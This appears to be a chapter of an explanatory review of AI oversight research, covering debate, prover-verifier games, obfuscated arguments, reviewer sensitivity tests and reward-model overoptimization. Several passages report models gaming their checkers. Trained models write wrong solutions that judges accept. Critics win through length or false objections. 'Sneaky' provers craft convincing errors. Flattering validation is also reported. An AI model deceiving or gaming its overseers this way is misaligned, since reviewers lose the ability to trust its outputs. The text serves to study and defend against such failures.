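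Preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), 835 people read texts on ten divisive political issues. The model changed readers' attitudes more after training on examples of persuasive argument than after an earlier stage of training on conspiracy material (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations). A further stage of preference training added almost nothing (0.03). This doesn't contradict the results on false claims, because the model had already learned to persuade and the study measured attitudes on questions with no agreed answer. But it is a reason not to assume that every round of preference training makes reviewers easier to persuade.

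Part of the problem may be that people like validation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of recent research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users preferred the validating answers, although these made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Training a model on those preferences would reward validation. The review also covers work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Because this training targeted warmth directly, it shows what can happen when a model acquires a style that users may like, but it doesn't show what training on user ratings alone would produce.

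Approval can also improve accuracy for a while. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded when an AI evaluator judged its reasoning favourably. Accuracy rose strongly at first but collapsed with much longer training. The reward kept rising because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

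## Training models against an opponent or a checker

A rater assessing an AI model's answer often has only the model's own explanation to judge it by. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding an opponent, a method they called debate. Two AI models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each is rewarded for winning. Supporters hope that lying will be a losing strategy because the opponent has an incentive to expose it.

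### Debate against a lone adviser

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this hope. A judge who could not read a science-fiction story had to choose between the right answer to a question about it and the most tempting wrong one. In a debate, two copies of a model that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison format, known as consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so debate judges didn't get more to read.

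A program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. A debater who invented the line about Marta's bank wanting its money by Friday would therefore have gained little from it.

| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much of the gap. Human judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. In debates where the judge asked no questions, 94% of the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were correct, and these covered 65% of the questions. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

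Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by having one model write several versions of each argument and another pick the version most likely to win over a judge. The model that picked was not told which answer was right. With AI judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate when the speakers were debaters but less accurate when they were advisers.

The two acceptance rates help explain the difference. An adviser is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the true acceptance rate, *t*, and the share of wrong advisers the judge rejects, 1 − *f*:

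accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2

The AI judge's 54% accuracy means that it agreed with right advisers only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. For people, the difference was 56 points. As advisers became more persuasive, judges agreed with them more often overall, but their accuracy fell, so this difference shrank. Judges must therefore have accepted more wrong answers.

In a debate, a judge who accepts the wrong answer has to reject the right one, so greater persuasiveness can't make the judge accept both more often. The result depends on which side gains more from the added persuasiveness. Here the side with the right answer gained more, perhaps because the stories contained better quotations for it. Khan and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser's wrong arguments had more room to improve because ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers.

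The researchers selected persuasive arguments but didn't train models to produce them. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and they differed from the judge only in having read the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Later experiments

Debate has also helped people judge real claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed statements about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser. The adviser tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong.

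AI judges are less predictable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again finds no benefit from a lone adviser: accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. In one set of debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068) and may be due to chance, but it's a reason not to assume that every capable model will benefit from hearing both sides.

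Most of these comparisons are somewhat unfair to the adviser because they make it defend a randomly chosen answer, which exaggerates the advantage of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But an everyday assistant usually argues for the answer it considers right, and it may be right far more than half the time.

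*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap. A model proposed its own answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

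Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is what a good critic should achieve.

In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself once a critic had spoken. For example, if a critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can find out whether that is true by working through the program with that input. If the judge merely notes that the critic disagrees, it has only a second opinion, which isn't very reliable if the critic is no more able than the judge.

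Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it spots errors better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

### Training with a critic

The previous experiments tested finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style maths problems from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic, and the judge read both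 the solution and the critique before deciding.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a third version, which they trained directly on the right answers for comparison.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
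| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate's gain of about two points closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

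The critic could also exploit the judge, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was wrong. In early trials its critiques grew steadily longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a set limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take steps like this.

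They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Such a critic could get a correct proof rejected by claiming a gap that isn't there. If false objections become convincing, true acceptance falls, and authors may start writing their solutions to survive false objections rather than valid ones.

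A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds don't help, but they tested only models that had already been trained. A reply may matter more during training, when it can stop a critic from being rewarded for false objections.

### Prover-verifier games

Another method trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Even when developers have an answer key, training a model only to get answers right can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a large model only for right answers to grade-school maths questions. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier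 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging the highly trained model's solutions as in judging those of a less trained one.

The researchers' remedy uses a small model, the verifier, and a large one, the prover. In their main experiments, the prover's original training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. Training goes in rounds:

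1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the answer key. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a high reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.
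3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start again with fresh copies of both models.

The reward formula compares a solution's verifier score with the average for that problem. A solution that scores below average gets a fixed penalty. One that scores above average earns the difference if it suits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore loses most when the verifier gives its wrong solution a high score. Ordinary RLHF has no such penalty because the reward model doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

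One of the problems shows how the sneaky prover changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9, but gave five times 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15, and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly to reach 75. Checking the arithmetic is enough to catch the first error, but catching the second requires going back to the question.

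Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The same process can produce both clear, correct solutions and convincing wrong ones, so a developer needs to be sure which role the prover is playing.

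When the verifier was about one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a very small model can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

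They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. This comes from another flawed pilot, so it's only a hint that the answer key mattered.

### The price of answers people can check

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

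Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how people use the answers. Suppose people accept 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones from the clearer model, but 85% and 35% from the more accurate one (the acceptance rates are invented). Out of 100 answers from each model, they accept 57 of the clearer model's 60 correct answers and 4 of its 40 wrong ones, compared with 68 of 80 and 7 of 20 for the more accurate model. The clearer model's accepted answers are slightly more reliable, at 93% correct against 91%, but there are fewer of them. A student practising maths might prefer the extra correct answers, while an engineer calculating the load on a bridge would probably prefer fewer accepted mistakes.

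Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. One finds the answer, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the first model was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and their version of the original method 22.3%. The comparison may overstate the benefit of using a translator, because the original method did not let the model reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could explain part of its poor accuracy.

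The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. The translator also has to preserve the first model's mistakes, and about 43% of that model's answers were wrong. The translator is useful only if it makes those mistakes easier to see. If it smooths over a bad step, it makes a wrong answer harder to challenge, as the analyst's forty-page appendix did.

Both versions of the game need an answer key during training, and grade-school maths has one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects that have answer keys would also write checkable solutions in subjects that don't, but they trained on only one dataset and couldn't test this.

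### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, including questions whose full argument is too long for anyone to read. In the more ambitious versions, the debaters break a long argument into parts, the critic picks a part that looks wrong, and they keep dividing that part until the judge can check a single step without reading the rest.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debate can fail even when the critic knows the conclusion is false. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

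Suppose a debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. Neither debater knows which, so the critic can only pick steps at random for the judge, who has time to check ten. The chance that all ten are correct is 99%, compared with 100% if the argument were sound. A judge who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only 50.25% after finding no error in the ten steps (1 / (1 + 0.99)). In Mayo's terms, the argument has passed a test that it was almost certain to pass even with an error in it.

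The critic can object that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has no easy way to tell who is right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors, and if the number is suitably chosen, nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't tell which without making progress toward finding the factors. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater divides the range again. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could probably persuade the judge that its own proof is much easier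 to check. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

A dishonest debater can build an argument like this without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who chooses a supporting claim that is likely to be true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is less than 0.1% (0.5¹⁰), though each one sounds reasonable by itself. The debater can then use whichever claims are false to support the wrong answer.

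Honest experts can face a similar difficulty. A physicist may recognise an answer from long experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to someone without that experience. She may also be no better than her opponent at finding a mistake in an argument she would never have used.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by changing the critic's task. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

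Suppose the large number's smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of ten ranges. A dishonest prover claims that none of the ten contains a factor. The estimator replies that one of them must, and gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. The prover then has to choose a range and say that 90% is too low. If a person could check that range directly, the prover would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. In the original kind of debate, the estimator would have had to choose the range with the factor to win.

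An honest prover can still do well. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the prover can keep choosing a part that the estimator has underrated, until the estimator contradicts itself or a person checks the answer. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so showing near the end that the estimator was wrong makes up for earlier losses.

For this to work, an honest prover must know the answers to all the smaller claims in at least one suitable breakdown. The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε.

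Their example concerns a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. If there are 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and 100 of those would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. If each of the 400 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the errors always come in groups of 100, the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong. If exactly one step is always wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, a 10% chance of error in each step makes the argument fail every time, so its ρ is 10.

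The difference grows with the number of rounds, *d*. The theory guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller the minimum, the more debates developers need before the benefit of honesty is detectable in training.

An unstable argument loses on average even if it is correct. The protocol still protects against dishonest provers, so it accepts few false claims but also rejects some true ones. This might be a sensible trade for a safety check, but a long mathematical proof is unstable because it depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping their protocol for less exact ones.

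The result is a theorem, not an experiment. Its guarantee covers average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 revision corrects this error.

The proof constructs a good estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, so it shows that one exists but not that training would find it. The upper bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each breakdown. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. A much smaller estimator may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one small enough to be practical.

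### What a useful critic needs

Where criticism made verdicts or answers more accurate, the critic generally benefited from exposing errors, could see the evidence, and was capable enough to keep up with the author.

Even a well-informed helper may be of little use without the first of these. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers an AI's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and let them check the answers online. Half also received questions to research, which the same AI wrote to help them test its claims. This guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

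Reading the case for both sides may help more. In a preliminary experiment, the AI alone was right 75% of the time, people who discussed the questions with it 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both answers 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same work, reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Still, neither group did better than someone who accepted every AI answer would have, so their oversight added little.

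A critic's reward must also depend on finding real errors, as the long-winded maths critic shows. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

Evidence is easier to provide for some subjects than for others. A checker can search a story for a quotation or run a program. In the disputed RLHF experiment on reading, the reward model did not have the passage, and a critic without it could not have exposed an invented quotation either. Khan and colleagues expect the same difficulty with a model's general knowledge, which may have no source to look up.

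Overseers may find it harder to keep pace as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but every method did worse as the supervised model grew stronger. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people most often made mistakes because the correct side argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as author and critic, which prevents a gap in ability between them, but both can still be unable to find a single bad step among a thousand.

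## How to test whether a claim improved or only its defence

A critic may help a reviewer, but someone still has to check whether the claims the reviewer accepts are now correct more often. A rise in acceptances doesn't show this, so a tester needs evidence beyond the reviewers' verdicts, such as claims she already knows to be right or wrong, a better-informed second reviewer, a record of what each author changed, or a later result.

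### Sensitivity and threshold

An approval rate mixes together how well a reviewer distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones and how readily the reviewer accepts claims of either kind. Signal detection theory separates the two. The theory assumes that each claim makes an impression of some strength on the reviewer, who accepts every claim whose impression exceeds a certain threshold. Correct claims make stronger impressions on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that the reviewer accepts claims readily.

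Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. With *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate, they are:

d′ = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84.

| | True acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | *c* | Approval if half the claims are correct |
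|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 50% |
| Assistance raises both rates | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 | 87.5% |

In this invented case, assistance cuts reviewers' sensitivity by more than half and makes their threshold much more lenient. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.68 while true acceptance rose to 0.95, leniency alone would have raised false acceptance to about 0.48. It rose to 0.80 because reviewers also became less able to tell correct claims from wrong ones.

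You can't tell any of this from the approval rate, because it also depends on how many claims are correct. It would also be 87.5% if 90% of claims were correct and reviewers accepted 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 98% of accepted claims would then be correct, compared with 54% in the table's second row.

Accuracy can be misleading too. Dong and colleagues describe two language models that had to decide when to use a software tool. Their accuracy was 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

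The calculated threshold can become more lenient even if reviewers' standards haven't changed. If assistance makes every claim look better by the same amount, reviewers will accept more correct and wrong claims, and the formulas give the same result as if standards had dropped. The formulas are also based on the assumption that impressions of correct and wrong claims vary equally.

Nor is leniency always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when someone is checking AI-assisted work for errors. The checker should flag a statement when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong statement as from a true one, where:

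β = (share of true statements / share of wrong ones) × (stakes for a true statement / stakes for a wrong one)

The stakes are the difference in value between handling a statement properly and mishandling it. If 90% of statements are true and the stakes are the same for true and wrong statements, the best threshold, β, is 9, so the checker should flag only fairly clear errors. If the stakes are nine times higher for wrong statements, β falls to 1. A loss of sensitivity, by contrast, is harmful at any threshold.

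### Change only the presentation

The first test is to rewrite each paper in a set, changing only the presentation, and send the originals and rewrites to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the rewrites score higher, the reviewers are responding to presentation. The experiments on repackaged papers followed this plan.

The test fails if the rewriting alters the claims, so somebody has to compare the two versions. It can also wrongly treat a higher score as a fault when clearer wording has helped a reviewer understand sound work. A reviewer who gives everything the same score will also pass. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review 165 conference submissions. When the models saw only the text, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human referees gave the clear rejections 3.4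 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Models like these may pass the test only because they barely distinguish strong papers from weak ones.

The test therefore needs a second set of edits that damage the substance. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made both kinds of edit to 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke the reasoning, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or shrinking a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. Others changed only the spelling, grammar or layout. A good reviewer should become more critical after the first kind and barely react to the second.

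None of the AI reviewers, most of which used models from 2024 or 2025, reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to surface changes. This was true of their scores, their tone and how much they discussed soundness. The same analysis clearly detected the reaction of a simulated reviewer that always reported the flaw, so it could have found an effect that large.

### Plant errors

A tester can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by inserting known errors into sound papers, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many of the errors the reviewers find. In Mayo's terms, this estimates how severe a test the review is for each kind of error.

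Two recent studies used AI reviewers based on GPT-5.5 and got similar results. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A third study, *ProReviewer* (2026), tested several review systems on papers that each had one faulty finding, result or conclusion.

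| Study | Papers | Share of planted errors found | Found by all reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 | 71% by the best system, 30% by the worst | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | 71.6% by the best system | 83.3% (six models) |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | 27% by the best system | Not reported |
| Alharbi | 55 | 12.1% on average, 22.2% when told to cross-check | Not reported |

The studies tested different models on different errors and counted success differently, so the table isn't a ranking. *ProReviewer* counted an error only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and its system sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review. AI reviewers have also flagged suspected fabrication and still given the paper an accepting score, so a planted-error test should record the verdict as well as the comments.

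The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting information. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A reviewer can catch a false number by comparing it with a table, but nothing in the text points to a missing sentence. An AI tool that lists objections to a draft may have the same weakness.

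Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different models found many more, which is a good reason to use reviewers from several developers.

Planted-error tests that count only the errors found have a serious gap, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that found 71 of the errors Litvak planted. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but he didn't check them. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in their planted-error test either. However, they analysed 283 comments that users of a public version of their system had voted down, and an AI classifier attributed 109 of those votes to objections that were wrong. A full test would include papers without planted errors and have experts check the objections to them.

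The planted errors may also be unlike real ones, or not be errors at all. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to write the errors, then inspected 40 and judged 33 valid. Low scores don't show that AI reviewers are worse than people. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the papers.

### Give right and wrong claims the same help

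The most direct way to test an AI tool is to collect sound and faulty reports, have authors revise a randomly chosen half of each kind with the tool, and send all the reports to reviewers. The tester can then compare how often reviewers accept sound and faulty reports with and without the tool's help, and calculate the change in d′, which measures how well reviewers tell the two kinds apart.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with restaurant recommendations in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five AI reviewers had to accept or reject each recommendation, which either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers gave right and wrong recommendations the same range of explanations, from none to a detailed list of checks the recommending assistant had supposedly carried out.

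The reviewers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations throughout, even when the accounts were longer. But with longer accounts, the reviewer that reacted most went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. Someone who saw only the falling approval rate might have concluded that the recommendations were getting worse. The customer review that exposed the error was always available, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an account helps to hide a fault.

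Revision can also make a wrong claim right, so the tester has to judge correctness again afterwards. Suppose 100 authors use the tool to revise faulty reports, and 30 correct the fault while 70 only defend it. A committee then accepts 27 of the corrected reports and 42 of the others. A tester who still counts all 100 as wrong will calculate a false acceptance rate of 69% and miss the 30 corrections. The real rate is 60% (42 / 70). Reports that were sound at the start also need rechecking, because AI tools sometimes add invented results.

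### Record what each revision changed

Someone who doesn't know the reviewers' scores can compare the two versions of a report and record whether the author responded to each objection by correcting the error, adding evidence, narrowing the claim or only rewording it. If scores rise mostly for reports that were only reworded, the tool is probably helping authors defend their claims rather than improve them.

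*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) shows why scores alone can't establish whether a claim improved or only its defence. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant errors in them, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The same model and a smaller one then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the fix and once without. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without.

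A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the larger model's two revisions of each answer. In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. The judge should have chosen that revision every time, but did so in 54.6% of cases. In a similar test on real conversations, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time.

Yet when the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted error of the same kind, it preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time. The 205 cases were unusually hard, because the revising model had failed to fix them without help. Still, the contrast suggests that a test in which only the error changes can greatly overstate how well a reviewer will catch errors after an AI tool has rewritten everything around them.

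Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model sort the changes into content (facts, completeness and logic) and style (tone, conciseness and formatting). Revisions made with feedback had a higher proportion of content changes. They conclude that the judge favoured stylistic changes over real corrections.

The result for real conversations is less reliable. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on these conversations it agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the planted errors, kappa was 0.81.

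Sorting revisions can go wrong in other ways. An invented experiment looks like added evidence, so whoever sorts the revisions needs the data and code. Rewording can also be the right response when the critic has misread the report.

### Bring in a fresh reviewer

The score from a held-out reviewer, whose judgements played no part in the work, shows how much of an improvement was specific to the original reviewer. The held-out reviewer should also have more time, evidence or skill, because a second committee with the same ten minutes and no data would probably overlook the same roadworks as the first. The city could draw a random sample of reports accepted before and after its analysts got the AI tool, and give a traffic engineer a day and the raw data to check each one.

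The sample has to be reasonably large. If the engineer finds no mistakes in 60 accepted reports, up to about 5% of all accepted reports may still contain mistakes she could detect. She may also miss some kinds of mistake, which the city could check by planting a few in the reports she reviews.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements for language models trained with RLHF, because a high score from the reward model isn't enough. An AI judge is cheaper than human judges but may miss the same errors as the author. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger revising model judge a smaller model's revisions. It picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it.

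A held-out reviewer also doesn't stay held out for long. If a developer tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one the reviewer rates highest, the developer has begun to optimise for that reviewer too.

### Wait for the outcome

Some claims can be tested against outcomes that argument can't change, such as whether a bridge carries its load or whether other researchers find the same effect when they repeat an experiment. The tester records what each claim predicts, waits for the outcomes, and compares them for claims made with and without AI help. This can reveal mistakes that every reviewer missed. For example, the shopping assistants' customers were satisfied until they learned what they had bought.

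A drop in the replication rate can show that accepted claims have become less reliable, but the rate does not equal the share of those claims that are correct. Suppose a repeat experiment finds a real effect 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If 80% of accepted claims are correct, 65% will replicate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05). If only 54% are correct, about 45% will.

Waiting for outcomes takes time. People tend to repeat only the experiments that interest them, so the tester should choose the claims at random. An outcome can also mislead. Bus journeys may get faster next year because petrol prices rose, even if the bus lanes had no effect. And some claims, such as a court's reading of a statute, may never have an outcome that settles them.

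### When a reward model stops working

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as answers are increasingly optimised against a fixed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first, then fell even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

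One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the true score followed a simple curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, true quality peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers it to 0.66.

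In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more preference data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model acted like stopping optimisation earlier, and gave no better true score for the same amount of drift.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail when training changes the answers but not the reward model. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an invented statistic, and the reward model overrates those answers but judges all the others well. It will score very well in a test on ordinary answers. Training then favours invented statistics until 60 answers in a hundred contain one, and the same reward model is wrong most of the time.

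The obvious remedy is to keep updating the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift towards methods that update the reward model and the language model together. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows the decline in quality, but each round helps less than the last.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted scores with measured results. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They estimated that testing every proposal would have cost over $16 million, so they used a second model to predict the results from records of past experiments. When those records stayed fixed, the second model's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. When the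 researchers regularly tested some of the new proposals and added the results to the records, its accuracy finished at 61%.

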